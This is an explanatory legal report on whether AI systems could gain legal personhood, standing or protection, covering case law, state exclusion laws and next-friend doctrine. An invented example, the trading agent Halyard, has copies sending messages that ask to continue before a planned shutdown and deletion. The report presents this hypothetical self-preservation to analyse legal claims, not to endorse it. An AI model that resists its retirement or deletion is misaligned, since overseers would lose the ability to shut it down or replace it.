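# Legal routes by which an AI system might gain standing or protections

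## What legal standing, personhood and protection mean

A legal person is anything the law treats as able to hold rights or duties in its own name. Human beings, companies, universities and states are all legal persons. India has extended the status to temples and New Zealand to a river, but no country has extended it to an AI system. The law treats an AI system as a thing that someone owns or operates, and when it causes damage or makes a bad trade, the people and companies behind it are legally responsible.

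*How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (Alexander, Simon and Pinard, 2025) surveyed the law and found that AI systems count as objects wherever the law has ruled on their status. Legal systems have long had ways to hold a person liable for harm caused by an object. Manufacturers are liable for defective goods, and owners can be liable for their animals even when they were not at fault. Contracts made by software follow the same pattern. *From Slaves to Synths?* (Chesterman, 2026) notes that electronic agents already conclude trades. In the United States, the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act makes those trades valid without making the software a party to them. Users are bound by the algorithm's errors much as they are by their own mistakes in writing.

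This arrangement works less well when nobody can say which human or company was responsible. The Law Commission's *AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper from the law reform body for England and Wales, traces many of the legal problems around AI partly to AI's lack of legal personality, so it ends by considering whether some systems should have it. In 2017, Saudi Arabia had already announced "citizenship" for a robot called Sophia, and the European Parliament had raised the possibility of a special legal status for robots. The Parliament's suggestion went no further, and Chesterman regards these gestures as publicity stunts.

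The US Copyright Office refused to register an artwork that Stephen Thaler submitted with an AI system as its author, because an author must be human. The Office also withdrew protection from the AI-generated pictures in Kris Kashtanova's book *Zarya of the Dawn*. Forrest (2024), a former federal judge, notes in *The Ethics and Challenges of Legal Personhood for AI* that both decisions depended on the wording of a statute and did not address the legal status of AI. James (2026), in *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*, reports a bill that would rule out legal personhood for AI.

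### Natural and juristic persons

A natural person is a human being whom the law recognises as a person, with rights held for his or her own sake. The status begins at birth, and modern human rights law forbids states to take it away. A juristic person is a non-human legal person, such as a company, that the law creates for a purpose. In *Legal Personhood*, Kurki (2023) traces the idea of a juristic person back to Roman cities, which could own property and make contracts. Medieval church lawyers needed the idea to explain how monasteries could hold property when monks could own nothing. Pope Innocent IV held that a monastery was a fictional person, which could have assets but could not be excommunicated.

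Alexander and colleagues say that the law creates juristic persons but recognises natural ones. A legislature can create a company and later dissolve it, which it cannot do to a human being. They apply the same reasoning to rivers, arguing that the legal person is an organisation, connected to a group of humans, with rights and duties concerning the river, while the water itself remains an object. If that is right, a statute that let an AI system run a company would create a new legal person separate from the system, without changing the system's own legal status.

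Kurki is more doubtful that human beings are legal persons by nature. Their status also depends on legal decisions, and the law has at various times withheld all or part of it from slaves and married women. The two positions can be reconciled, since facts about human beings may be the reason for recognising them as persons even though the law still has to determine the consequences of that recognition.

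Companies usually also have limited liability, which means that their owners lose only what they put in if the company cannot pay its debts. If a company with £50,000 in assets causes £2 million of damage, the victims share the £50,000 and the shareholders do not have to pay the rest. Limited liability is separate from personhood, and English law attaches conditions to it. The Law Commission lists registration with the state, disclosure of the directors and of the people with significant control, and annual accounts.

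Much of the argument about AI personhood is about this grant. Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank, whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026), treats AI personhood as limited liability combined with "asset partitioning", the separation of an entity's assets from its owners' assets. Chesterman illustrates the danger with a self-driving car. If the car were its own legal person, the manufacturer could tell an injured pedestrian to collect from the car, which might own nothing.

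### A bundle of powers, duties and protections

Lawyers often treat legal personhood as all or nothing. In a 2015 case about chimpanzees, a New York judge wrote that there is no in-between position. Kurki calls this family of ideas the Orthodox View and grants that it is easy to explain and draws clear boundaries, but some cases don't fit it well. Slaves in the American South were property, yet they were liable under criminal law and could appeal convictions. Cruelty statutes today protect animals in ways that many theorists would call rights, even though animals are also property.

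Kurki instead treats personhood as a bundle of separate "incidents", most of which an entity can have without the others. Some protect life, liberty and bodily integrity, or protect against being owned. Others concern property or access to a remedy, such as standing in court and recognition as the victim of a crime. These are passive incidents, and a newborn baby has all of them. An adult also has active incidents, which allow her to make contracts without a representative and make her answerable for her own wrongs and crimes.

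The word "capacity" causes confusion because lawyers use it both for the ability to hold rights and for the ability to exercise them alone. A baby has only the first. An opponent who argues that an AI system cannot be a legal person because it cannot instruct a lawyer or bear blame has to explain why the same argument does not exclude infants. A supporter cannot infer a right not to be harmed from a system's skill at negotiation, because that skill is relevant only to exercising rights.

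In one of Kurki's thought experiments, a woman can own property and enter contracts, but anyone may hit or kill her without legal consequence. It would be odd to call her a legal person. A company form would put an AI system in a similar position. The company could hold a bank account and sue its debtors, but those powers would not stop the developer from deleting the model that runs it.

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), most of whom work at Google DeepMind, propose in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* that the bundle of rights and responsibilities be taken apart and different bundles assembled for different AI systems. They ask which rights and responsibilities would be useful, and set aside what an AI system "really" is. They offer two models. The first is maritime law, which allows a court to arrest a ship and sell it to pay a claim when the owner is out of reach. They suggest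 that a court might likewise seize the funds or software of an AI agent that has outlived its owner. The second is the Whanganui River in New Zealand, which local Māori regard as an ancestor, and whose bundle instead emphasises what people owe to it.

Alexander and colleagues read the ship cases differently, and their reading is safer for anyone drafting a claim. When the United States sued 422 casks of wine in the 1820s, naming the casks as the defendant let the court decide who should have the wine but gave the casks no standing. An arrested ship likewise gets nothing from the proceedings, so the precedent helps a creditor reach an AI system's assets but does very little for someone who wants to protect the system.

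Kurki admits that the bundle view leaves the boundaries of personhood vague. It also makes the word "person" less useful in an argument than advocates tend to hope. Lawyers usually infer that an entity is a person from the rights and duties it already has, and can only sometimes deduce those rights from personhood. A claim for an AI system is therefore stronger if it specifies the particular power or protection sought.

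### A place in court, a legal status, or protection without either

Standing is the right to bring a particular claim before a court, usually because of an injury the court can remedy. It is much narrower than personhood. A company is a legal person, but it has no standing to sue over a stranger's injury in somebody else's shop. An entity that cannot act for itself also needs a human to bring the claim, either a next friend for a single case or a guardian over a longer period. A successful claimant gets a remedy for the injury, and perhaps a precedent.

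A legal status lasts beyond a single case. It lets an entity hold property, make contracts, sue and be sued, and it normally brings duties as well as powers. Because this is a larger request, a court that would stop a single act of destruction may well hesitate to create a new class of litigant.

The law can protect something that has neither standing nor personhood. Kurki gives the example of a historic house that nobody may demolish. The rule binds the owner and officials enforce it, but no one supposes that the house is a person. Animal cruelty statutes work similarly. Chesterman thinks that laws against the wanton destruction of "social robots", machines built for company or care, could follow the same model, though he sees the purpose of such laws as protecting human sensibilities. The line between protection and personhood is not always clear. Some American states allow an owner to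 leave money in trust for a pet, and Kurki suggests that such an animal may already have one incident of personhood, the ability to own property.

### Whose interests recognition serves

Chesterman distinguishes inherent reasons for recognising a new legal person, which are that the entity deserves the status for its own moral worth, from instrumental reasons, which are that the status is useful to others. For example, the law treats a company as a person so that investors can pool money and creditors know whom to sue. Both kinds of reason can apply to a river, since people may value it for itself and also want clean water.

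For AI, the instrumental case for legal personhood is mostly about liability. The Law Commission says recognition could fill gaps in responsibility, encourage innovation by separating developers from liability, and give the systems themselves an incentive to behave safely. It also warns that developers could use AI systems as "liability shields", and that it would be difficult to give a system funds from which it could pay. The same separation from liability that could encourage innovation also creates the risk of a shield. Someone else has to bear the losses a developer avoids, and without compulsory capital or insurance that will often be the victim.

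The inherent case depends on whether AI systems have interests. Forrest expects that people may never be certain whether a given system is sentient, and she would give it the benefit of the doubt. Chesterman finds no evidence of consciousness in any present system and warns against treating eloquence as evidence of experience. Hoel and Aguirre (2026) argue in *The Rights Monster* that human-like rights require consciousness and that the architecture of current neural networks makes it unlikely. They also argue that even a conscious frontier system would have the wrong kind of consciousness for personhood, in part because such systems operate as swarms.

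Chesterman concludes that most states could make an AI system a legal person, that none must, and that all should refrain for now. The first claim is hard to dispute as a description of what legislatures can enact. His recommendation to refrain rests on his judgement about consciousness and his fear of liability shields, and a reader might accept one of those and reject the other. Even a sound moral argument for recognising an entity may not be enough in court because, as Kurki observes, it does not by itself legally oblige a judge to do so.

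The reason for granting an AI system legal personhood ought to determine which rights and duties it receives. If the aim is to compensate victims, the system needs assets and must be open to suit, but a right against deletion does not help. Protecting the system's own interests requires that kind of right and someone to enforce it, but not the power to trade. A proposal deserves suspicion if it is justified by one aim but would grant the rights and duties suited to the other.

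### An invented case: Halyard

Suppose a developer offers a trading agent called Halyard. Several thousand copies of it run on the developer's servers, all using the same model. Each copy keeps a record of one customer's instructions and past deals, and buys and sells cargo space on that customer's behalf. The customers have contracts with the developer. Halyard owns nothing, since the money and the cargo space belong to the customers.

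The developer now plans to retire Halyard. On a fixed date it will stop every copy, then delete the stored records and the model's weights (the numbers that training produced). Some copies have produced messages asking to continue. Several customers object because they rely on the service. A shipping firm complains that a fault common to all the copies cost it a lot of money.

Under present law the messages have no legal effect. A customer whose contract promised another year of service can sue, but only for their own loss. The shipping firm has to pursue the developer or the customers. Nobody can sue for an injury to Halyard, because the law does not recognise such an injury.

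A person who wants to change that outcome could ask for quite different things: a court order delaying the deletion, a registered entity to take over the trading business, or a rule requiring developers to archive the weights of retired models. The registered entity could prosper after Halyard itself was gone. She would also have to say whether "Halyard" means one copy, all the copies or the underlying model.

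Whether she objects to suspension or only to deletion also matters. Suspension stops a system but keeps its weights and state, so someone can restart it, whereas deletion destroys them. Alexander and Simon (2026), in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, argue that even if some future systems were natural persons with fundamental rights, American law would permit reversible suspension in almost every situation where safety called for it, but that permanent deletion would be harder to justify. A request to preserve Halyard's weights is therefore a much smaller demand on the developer, and on a court, than a request to keep thousands of copies running.

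The main routes differ in whose agreement she needs and in what she could win.

| Route | Who decides | Who speaks for the entity | What it can gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suit over a particular injury | Court | Next friend or guardian | A remedy for that injury |
| Habeas corpus, which makes a custodian justify holding someone | Court | Usually a next friend | Release from the custodian's control |
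| Special status like that of a river | Legislature | Guardians whom the statute names | Lasting personality and standing, with whatever protections the statute adds |
| Existing company form | Registrar, under current company law | The company's directors or managers | Property, contracts and a place in court for the company; no protection for the AI system itself |
| New company form for AI agents | Legislature first, then registrar | Whoever the new statute authorises | Similar powers, on conditions written for AI |
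| Protection without personhood | Legislature, or private parties by contract or trust | A regulator, trustee or contracting party, acting in its own name | Limits on deletion or treatment, with no new status |

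## Checking whether the law already excludes AI systems

Anyone considering a claim for an AI system such as Halyard should first find out whether the law already rules it out. They can start by checking whether a court has decided that the key word in the relevant statute, such as "person", "individual" or "author", means a human being, and then look for an exclusion law, a statute that bars courts or officials from treating an AI system as a legal person. Both checks are necessary in the United States, because a state exclusion law cannot change what a federal statute means, and a federal statute may exclude AI systems even in a state with no exclusion law.

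### How courts read "person"

The usual starting point is *Rowland v. California Men's Colony*, a 1993 US Supreme Court case. A council of prisoners had sued prison officials who stopped giving free tobacco to inmates without money. The council had no money either, so it asked to sue without paying court fees. A federal statute allowed this for "any person" who could not afford the fees. The council had a respectable argument that it qualified, because the Dictionary Act, which supplies default meanings for words in federal statutes, defines "person" to include associations and companies as well as individuals, unless the context indicates otherwise.

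The Court held, by five votes to four, that the context did indicate otherwise. Justice Souter, writing for the majority, looked at the provisions around the word. One let a judge ask a lawyer to represent a litigant too poor to hire one. This implied that the litigant might otherwise appear alone, but an association can appear only through a lawyer. Another used the word "poverty", which Souter took to be a human condition. The applicant had to swear an affidavit, which an association cannot do. Congress had also given no guidance on when an organisation, whose members might be rich, is too poor to pay. Justice Thomas replied for the dissenters that these practical difficulties did not show Congress had meant to depart from the default.

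The prisoners' council lost even though the Dictionary Act lists associations, and the Act does not list AI systems. The word "include" need not introduce a complete list, which leaves a little room to argue that AI systems are covered, but an advocate would still have to find something in the statute suggesting that Congress had machines in mind. She would then face Souter's kind of question about every neighbouring provision. For instance, if a statute lets any person sue over damage to their property, Halyard has no claim because it owns nothing.

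### Thaler's machine as inventor and author

Stephen Thaler named an AI system called DABUS as the inventor of a food container and an emergency light, and filed patent applications in several countries. The US patent office refused the US applications, and in 2022 the Federal Circuit, the appeal court for patents, upheld the refusal. The Patent Act defines an inventor as an "individual", and the Supreme Court had held in 2012, in a case about a different statute, that "individual" ordinarily means a human being unless Congress indicates otherwise. The Federal Circuit found no such indication in the Patent Act, which refers to the inventor as "himself or herself". In 2023 the Supreme Court declined to hear Thaler's appeal.

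Thaler had brief success abroad when an Australian judge accepted in 2021 that an "inventor" could be a thing that invents, but a full bench of the same court overturned his decision the next year. The UK Supreme Court ruled against Thaler in December 2023. South Africa did grant a patent naming DABUS, but its patent office does not examine whether an application deserves a patent.

His copyright case was a better test, because the Copyright Act does not define "author". The Copyright Office refused to register the artwork, and in March 2025 the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. inferred the word's meaning from the rest of the Act, much as Souter had done. Copyright belongs first to the author, so an author must be able to own property. It normally lasts for the author's life plus seventy years, some of the author's rights pass to a surviving spouse or children, and a transfer needs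 a signature. Where Congress mentioned machines, it treated them as tools. The court concluded that an author must be human, but left open whether the Constitution would let Congress decide otherwise.

Thaler pointed out that companies can be authors of their employees' work, but that is only because Congress wrote that the employer is "considered the author". A legislature could give an AI system one of these roles in the same way, by adding a sentence to the statute.

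Thaler then asked the Supreme Court whether a work that an AI system produces without a traditional human contribution can be copyrighted. SCOTUSblog's *Thaler v. Perlmutter* records that the government waived its right to respond, that the Court asked for a response anyway in November 2025, and that it refused to hear the case on 2 March 2026. The refusal leaves the appeals court's ruling in place but sets no precedent of its own, because the Supreme Court did not decide whether that ruling was right.

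An opponent of recognition can fairly cite these cases to show that courts read words about people as referring to humans unless a legislature has provided otherwise. The cases do not establish that an AI system can never be a legal person, because none of the courts had to decide that.

### What American courts have relied on since 1809

A claimant who finds no decision on her statute can consult a 2021 survey by the law professor Nadia Banteka, which covers American decisions since 1809 on what makes an artificial entity a legal person. Banteka searched for phrases such as "legal person" and "juridical person", left out cases about fetuses, and narrowed the results to fifty-three decisions. Ten came from the US Supreme Court, twenty-two from lower federal courts and twenty-one from state courts. She read the passages on personhood, labelled each ground the courts relied on, and counted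 how often each of the resulting thirty-two conditions appeared.

The courts' most common reason was that a statute made the entity a person, which they cited in 47% of the decisions. They cited the entity's right to sue and be sued in 40%, and found that a statute covered the entity by implication in 15%. Banteka found almost no mention of autonomy, intelligence or awareness, which scholars who write about AI personhood tend to discuss. Autonomy came up in one of the fifty-three decisions (2%).

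Banteka concludes that the case law does not support personhood for AI systems and should make legislators hesitate. The first claim is persuasive as a prediction of how a judge would rule now. A lawyer who bases her brief on Halyard's intelligence will be relying on something American courts have hardly ever treated as relevant. But the cases were about companies, associations and public bodies, so the courts had little reason to consider intelligence.

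Banteka also relies on some courts having mentioned that an entity was made up of individuals, which an AI system is not. This is weaker evidence, because a court can treat a company's members as a reason for recognising it without meaning that every legal person must have members. She herself points out that some of the most common grounds for recognition are circular. An entity gets the right to sue by being a legal person, so that right cannot easily explain why it became one.

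The survey is most useful for deciding whether to approach a court or a legislature. If courts mostly look for a statute, anyone seeking a lasting status for an AI system will probably need a legislature to pass one.

In a later chapter, *Legal Personhood and AI* (2024), Banteka considers how much personhood such a legislature should grant. She proposes that the more autonomous or aware a system is, the more restricted its personhood should be. Her reason, as the online commentary *Examining Batenka’s Legal Personhood Framework for Models* (which misspells her name) explains, is that personhood can shield the developer from liability. If more autonomous systems got more rights, a developer would get the most protection for releasing the system it could least control.

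This makes good sense as a rule about liability, but it looks backwards as a rule about the system's own interests, because the system most likely to have interests would get the least. A legislature could reduce the conflict by treating personhood as a bundle, as Kurki does. It could then withhold the powers that let a developer escape liability and decide separately about protecting the system from harm.

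### Whether recognition would make the law more coherent

When the statute is unclear and no law excludes AI systems, Alexander and colleagues suggest that a judge or legislator ask which classification would leave the law as a whole most coherent. A coherent body of law makes sense as a whole, and its rules and decisions are not contradictory, arbitrary or ad hoc. The idea owes most to the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who thought that law should follow from a single set of principles. Alexander and colleagues add that H. L. A. Hart and Joseph Raz, who disagreed with Dworkin about the foundations of law, also thought good law had to be consistent enough for people to predict and follow.

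They compare three options: keeping AI systems as objects, attaching juristic persons to some of them, and recognising some advanced systems as persons in their own right. They think the first is adequate for the systems that existed in 2025. Today's disputes over copyright and liability are awkward but manageable. The outcome of Thaler's copyright case, for example, involved no contradiction, because the picture had no human author and therefore no copyright.

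In Halyard's case, recognition could make things worse. If every copy were a person, retiring the service would end several thousand persons at once. If the model were a single person, it might be on both sides of a trade whenever one customer's copy sold cargo space to another's. Alexander and colleagues limit their case for personhood to systems that are "suitably individuated", meaning that it is clear where one ends and the next begins. Halyard would have difficulty meeting that condition.

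They do not expect the object classification to last for every system. People get attached to companions, and some owners of humanoid robots may want to marry them, leave them an inheritance or set them free, which no one can do with an object. If some states allowed this and others refused, courts would have to decide whether a robot that inherited a house in one state still owned it after moving to another. So the reasons against personhood under the test today could stop applying.

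Coherence helps a judge reason about a case when nobody can tell whether the AI system involved has experiences. But coherence alone does not settle what the AI deserves, since a legal system could be consistently unfair.

### The texts of the exclusion laws

Four American states had enacted exclusion laws by December 2026. Idaho passed the first in 2022, providing that AI, animals, objects and parts of the environment "shall not be granted personhood". In 2023, North Dakota amended its general definition of "person", which now "does not include" AI.

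Utah's law took effect in May 2024. Utah Code's *Legal personhood restricted* (2024) bars governmental entities from granting legal personhood to, or recognizing it in, any of eleven categories. AI is the first category listed, and the others include bodies of water, plants, weather and astronomical objects.

The difference between granting and recognising personhood could matter in court if, as Alexander and colleagues hold, the law merely recognises natural persons as persons. In Idaho, a lawyer for an AI system could try arguing that her client was already a person by nature, so she was not asking the judge to grant it personhood. The argument would probably fail, and Utah's wording rules it out.

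Tennessee took North Dakota's approach. Its original bill would also have defined "life" and limited "natural person" to living members of the human species. LegiList's *SB 837* shows that on 6 April 2026 the Senate replaced all this with a single clarification that "person", as used in the Tennessee Code, does not include AI, a computer algorithm, a software program, computer hardware or any type of machine.

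Some published lists still show Tennessee's bill as pending, including the one in *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit*, an essay in The Regulatory Review by Tony Rost, who runs an organisation called The Harder Problem. The bill was already law when the essay appeared in June 2026. The legislation tracker FastDemocracy shows votes of 93 to 2 in the House and 26 to 6 in the Senate, and records that the Senate version became Public Chapter 781 on 28 April. The law firm Orrick lists it among enacted laws with the date 23 April.

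Oklahoma's Senate never voted on HB3546. Rost reports that the House passed the bill by 94 to 2 in March 2026, which makes it sound close to enactment, but BillTrack50's *HB3546* (2026) gives the last action as 21 April and lists the bill as dead from 14 May. The sponsor, Representative Cody Maynard, said afterwards that he would look at ways to bring back some of his AI proposals, according to HPPR's *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order* (2026).

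Ohio's *H. B. No. 469* is the most far-reaching bill. It would declare AI systems "nonsentient entities" for all purposes of state law and deny them any form of legal personhood. It would void any marriage to an AI system and any appointment of one as a company officer, director or manager. An AI system could not own property or be held liable. The bill was still pending in June 2026 and will lapse if the legislature does not pass it before the two-year session ends at the end of the year.

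Rost found Utah's list of eleven categories in one Missouri proposal. Another, the AI Non-Sentience and Responsibility Act, follows Ohio and would declare AI systems "non-sentient entities". He listed Missouri as pending in June, but its regular session ends in mid-May, so a bill that had not passed by then would have to be reintroduced in 2027. The Kentucky proposal that James reported in September 2026 comes from Representative Adrielle Camuel, a Democrat. It would rule out personhood and stop anyone from using AI to avoid criminal liability. Kentucky's legislature does not meet in regular session again until January.

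### What each text blocks

The four enacted laws restrict what courts and officials may do. None of them makes it an offence to build an AI system that asks for rights, or to argue for one in public.

| State | Position in December 2026 | Court recognition of an AI system | An AI system as company manager | AI-run company registered in another state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idaho | Law since 2022 | Blocked, if recognising counts as granting | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
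| North Dakota | Law since 2023 | Blocked where a state statute depends on the word "person" | Blocked where a statute requires a manager to be a "person" | Company probably unaffected |
| Utah | Law since May 2024, under challenge in court | Blocked expressly | Not mentioned | Company probably unaffected |
| Tennessee | Law since April 2026 | Same as North Dakota | Same as North Dakota | Company probably unaffected |
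| Ohio | Bill | Would be blocked expressly | Appointment would be void | AI manager's appointment would be void on the bill's wording |
| Oklahoma | Bill, died May 2026 | Would have been blocked | Not mentioned | Companies recognised before November 2026 expressly exempt |

Tennessee's law is narrower than Utah's prohibition because it only defines a word in the state's statutes. A claim based on judge-made law or the state constitution does not obviously depend on that definition. In such a case, a Tennessee court would have to decide how much weight to give the legislature's view, and would probably follow it. A Utah court would have no such choice, because Utah's law applies to judges directly and overrides any other provision of law.

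How much Utah's law prohibits depends on what "legal personhood" covers. According to the Nonhuman Rights Project (2024), an American group that goes to court for animals, the law defines it as having any legal right or duty. On that definition, a court could not enforce even one small right in Halyard's name. A rule requiring developers to archive old models would be safer if it placed the duty on the developer and left enforcement to a regulator. Halyard would then hold no right to be recognised.

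An official in Utah or Tennessee who deals with an AI-run company is recognising the company, not the software. American courts also generally leave a company's internal affairs, including who may manage it, to the law of the state where it registered. If a state allowed AI-run companies, as a 2026 draft bill in Delaware would, companies registered there could therefore probably sue and make contracts in most states with exclusion laws. The enacted laws give little support to the objection that a company with no human in charge is simply an AI system under another name, but no court has ruled on it.

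Ohio's drafters saw the problem, and their ban on AI managers covers "any corporation, partnership, or other legal entity", with no exception for those registered elsewhere. The ban would conflict with the internal affairs rule, and an Ohio judge would have to choose which to apply. The bill would also allow piercing the corporate veil in some cases, which means collecting from those who control a company. One such case is when a company's backers deliberately left it without enough money to pay for the harm its AI might do. That provision would probably help an injured person more than the declaration that AI is not sentient.

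Even so, the bill leaves a gap. It makes the AI system's "owner" or user responsible for harm, and an owner can be a corporation. If the only owner the victim can pursue is a company with no money, the victim still has to prove one of the grounds for piercing the corporate veil.

### The sponsors' reasons and the missing review clause

One of the two main kinds of reason the sponsors give is that rights belong to human beings. In Public Radio Tulsa's *Oklahoma lawmaker proposes bill to prohibit AI from reaching personhood status* (2026), Maynard said that AI should have no more rights than a hammer. When asked how he could be sure that AI would never have an inner life, Ohio's sponsor answered "imago dei", the belief that human beings carry God's image. This argument does not depend on what AI systems turn out to be able to do, so new research will not change his mind.

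The other is accountability. Maynard said in the Oklahoma House of Representatives' *Maynard AI Safeguards Pass First Committee* (2026) that his bill would stop people from using AI "to claim legal standing or avoid accountability". Chesterman and the Law Commission share the worry about avoiding accountability, which doesn't depend on any view about consciousness. But the law already treats AI systems as objects, so a bare exclusion law mostly prevents a future change and doesn't help a victim who cannot work out which company was at fault.

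Tennessee's definition is the least suited to the problems cited in support of it. Tennessee House Republicans' *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026) cites companies that have appointed robots as chief executives, attempts to run chatbots for public office, and deaths linked to AI companions. The new definition may help with the first two where a statute requires a candidate or an officer to be a person. It doesn't affect the safety of companion apps, which is a matter for product liability and consumer law.

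In some states, the bills were mainly a response to efforts to win legal rights for nature or animals, and their sponsors may have given little thought to AI. In Washington, Representative Hunter Abell introduced a copy of Utah's list three months after voters in the city of Everett gave legal rights to the Snohomish River, and he called his bill a response to "a radical, anti-development agenda". In Utah, the bill's author cited litigation in New York over Happy, an elephant at the Bronx Zoo. *Utah passes new bill to define personhood amid environmentalist pushback* reported that members of a coalition to save the Great Salt Lake objected at a committee hearing that legal personhood might be a way to get water to the lake.

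Rost objects more to these laws having no end date than to the answer they give. He accepts that no current AI system is a strong candidate for consciousness under any leading theory. But he found no law among them with a sunset clause, which makes a law expire on a set date unless the legislature renews it, and none that requires a review of the science. He cites a survey in which 582 AI researchers gave a median chance of 25 to 30 percent that AI systems would have some form of inner experience within ten years. He would have put a ten-year sunset clause in Oklahoma's bill, or at least had the legislature look again if a body such as the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, found that understanding of AI's cognitive states had materially changed.

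Rost goes too far when he writes that the laws close the question permanently. Any of these legislatures can repeal its own statute by an ordinary vote, and may do so long before a ten-year sunset would take effect. A sunset would shift the burden of finding a majority from those who want to repeal the law to those who want to keep it. That matters a good deal if most legislators would rather avoid the subject.

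His objection is also stronger against some texts than others. Ohio's bill and Missouri's Non-Sentience Act would write into law a scientific claim that can turn out to be false. Tennessee's definition of "person" leaves out AI systems without making any claim about whether they are sentient, just as a definition that leaves out dogs does not deny that dogs feel pain. A legislator who accepts Rost's argument could support a text like Tennessee's with a review date added, and drop the language about sentience. She would lose very little, since the accountability argument does not need that language.

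### The challenge to Utah's law

The Nonhuman Rights Project, which had also brought the case about Happy, sued Utah in a state trial court in Salt Lake City on 29 January 2025. In its complaint (Nonhuman Rights Project (2025)), the group challenges the law "on its face", arguing that it is invalid in every application. Its main argument is that the law violates the separation of powers. Utah's definition of a governmental entity covers courts as well as the legislature, city and county councils, and agencies that make rules or decide cases, so the group argues that lawmakers have told judges what to conclude in cases that nobody has yet brought. The group also relies on other parts of the state constitution, including its guarantee of open courts.

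In March 2025, the State of Utah (2025) asked the judge to dismiss the case, arguing that the plaintiffs lacked standing and that the dispute was a political question, which courts leave to the elected branches. The group replied that it did have standing and that it was not asking the court to make any animal, lake or machine a person. It wants judges to be free to decide such questions when a case requires it (Davis, 2025, *NhRP argues Utah court must allow H.B. 249 lawsuit to proceed*).

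The complaint objects that the law binds both courts and future legislatures, but the argument is stronger for courts. A later Utah legislature could give the Great Salt Lake legal personality by passing a new statute, which would normally prevail over the older one, while judges cannot repeal a statute. However, legislatures often change judge-made law and routinely define who may sue. To accept the argument, the Utah court would have to explain why deciding who counts as a person is different.

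According to Rost, the case was still pending in June 2026. The group's review of its 2025 work mentioned the filing but no ruling. If the judge dismisses the suit for lack of standing, the law stays in force and its constitutionality remains undecided. If the group wins outright, the court will strike down the whole list, including AI, although the group itself is concerned with animals. Utah's courts could then consider a claim for an AI system, but the claimant would still have to persuade them with the same statutes and precedents as in a state that never passed an exclusion law.

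## Finding someone who may speak for the system: standing, next friends and guardians

Even where no law excludes AI systems, a human must bring the claim on the system's behalf. On 4 March 2026, Seth Brunell, a user of OpenAI's chatbot, asked a Vermont court to let him do this. He said he was the guardian of four entities he had identified in the software, called Alara, Lyra, Kael and Ember, and that a planned update would harm them or make them disappear. Judge Daniel Richardson denied his three emergency motions the same evening. The Vermont Superior Court's order in *Seth Brunell v. Open AI Opco, LLC* (2026) is a few pages long, but it covers most of the difficulties that a self-appointed representative of an AI system will face.

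### Why the Vermont judge refused

Brunell wanted the court to issue a temporary restraining order, which briefly keeps things as they are, before OpenAI could respond. Vermont's rules allow this only when sworn facts clearly show that the applicant will suffer immediate and irreparable injury before the other side can respond. The judge also weighs the harm to others, the applicant's chance of winning and the public interest.

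Richardson first considered Brunell's claim to be a guardian and found no legal relationship between him and the entities. He then set aside the "substantial question" of whether the chat logs showed any autonomous entities and listed the motion's assumptions: that the entities were autonomous and had free will, that their rights outweighed OpenAI's right to control its own software, that they could make Brunell their representative, and that he could then sue for them.

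A better-prepared claimant would not try to prove all of this. Infants have rights even though they cannot choose a representative, and nobody asks whether a company has free will. The assumption about rights matters most, because if OpenAI owes the entities nothing, it makes no difference who speaks for them.

The judge's next objection combined two rules. A person without a law licence may represent himself in court but not somebody else, and a litigant generally may not rely on another person's legal rights. Hiring a lawyer would have satisfied only the first rule, which courts apply strictly even within families. The Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, turned away a woman who wanted to act for her mother without an attorney.

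Brunell also complained of his own losses, saying that he had lost contact with the entities and that his income had been disrupted. Richardson treated access to the chatbot as a matter of contract. He noted that there was no evidence of what the income was, and that the loss was not irreparable because a court can compensate for lost money later.

Someone suing over Halyard, the invented trading agent, would have a better argument on this last point, since nobody can reverse a deletion as they might an update. But the Vermont rule concerns injury to the applicant. A customer's injury would probably be money again, and if Halyard is the applicant, the person suing must still show that she may represent it.

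Richardson refused only an emergency order made without hearing OpenAI. He said he would set a hearing on a preliminary injunction, a longer-lasting order, once Brunell had formally delivered the court papers to the company. Brunell's lack of standing to sue for the entities would still have been a problem at that hearing. No later ruling in the case appears to have been published by early December 2026.

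### The next-friend test

The leading American test for next friends comes from *Whitmore v. Arkansas* (1990), a death-penalty case. An Arkansas jury convicted Ronald Simmons of several murders, and he accepted his death sentence and gave up his right to appeal. Jonas Whitmore, another prisoner on the state's death row, tried to appeal on Simmons's behalf, but the U.S. Supreme Court refused to let him.

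The Court explained that the prisoner remains the real party to the case and the next friend does not become one. The next friend has to explain why the prisoner cannot appear for himself, for instance because he is mentally incompetent or out of reach. In an earlier case, a woman had petitioned for her brother, whom the military was holding in Korea. The next friend must also be "truly dedicated" to the party's best interests, and some courts had added that the next friend needs a significant relationship with the party. One court had rejected a prisoner's minister and first cousin.

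The would-be next friend has to prove all this. The Court wanted to keep out "intruders or uninvited meddlers", and to stop people with a general complaint about how the government applies the law from getting into court by relying on someone else's injury. Whitmore failed on the first condition. The Arkansas courts had found Simmons competent, and he had said plainly that he did not want to appeal.

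This condition is awkward for Halyard's advocate. If she relies on the messages in which copies ask to continue, she implies that Halyard can form and express wishes. On that view, a copy that says it does not mind being retired has apparently given up its claim, as Simmons did. If she says instead that Halyard is incompetent, she weakens her best evidence of what it wants. Her safer argument is that Halyard cannot get to a court, because it runs on the developer's servers, the developer controls what it can send out, and no court would accept a document it filed. The man in Korea similarly could not get to one.

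She would have more trouble showing a significant relationship. A customer may have dealt with one copy of Halyard every day for years and have no connection with the thousands of others. The engineer who knows the underlying model best probably works for the developer. Courts have faced this difficulty with children in state care. In a case that reached the First Circuit, Rhode Island's Child Advocate, a public official, wanted to sue over failings in the foster system. The Advocate had found others to act as next friends, explaining that the people closest to the children either had possible conflicts of interest or had declined to take part. In 2010 the appeals court let the case go ahead without requiring a significant relationship. An advocate for an AI system could use the same reasoning, but nobody disputed that the foster children had rights.

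Justice Marshall, joined by Justice Brennan, dissented in *Whitmore*. He thought the Court could relax a judge-made rule when enforcing it would let a state execute a man without any appellate review. Someone trying to prevent an AI system's permanent deletion could make a similar argument, but it would rest on a dissent, and Marshall was writing about a person whose constitutional rights were not in doubt.

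### When the plaintiff is an animal

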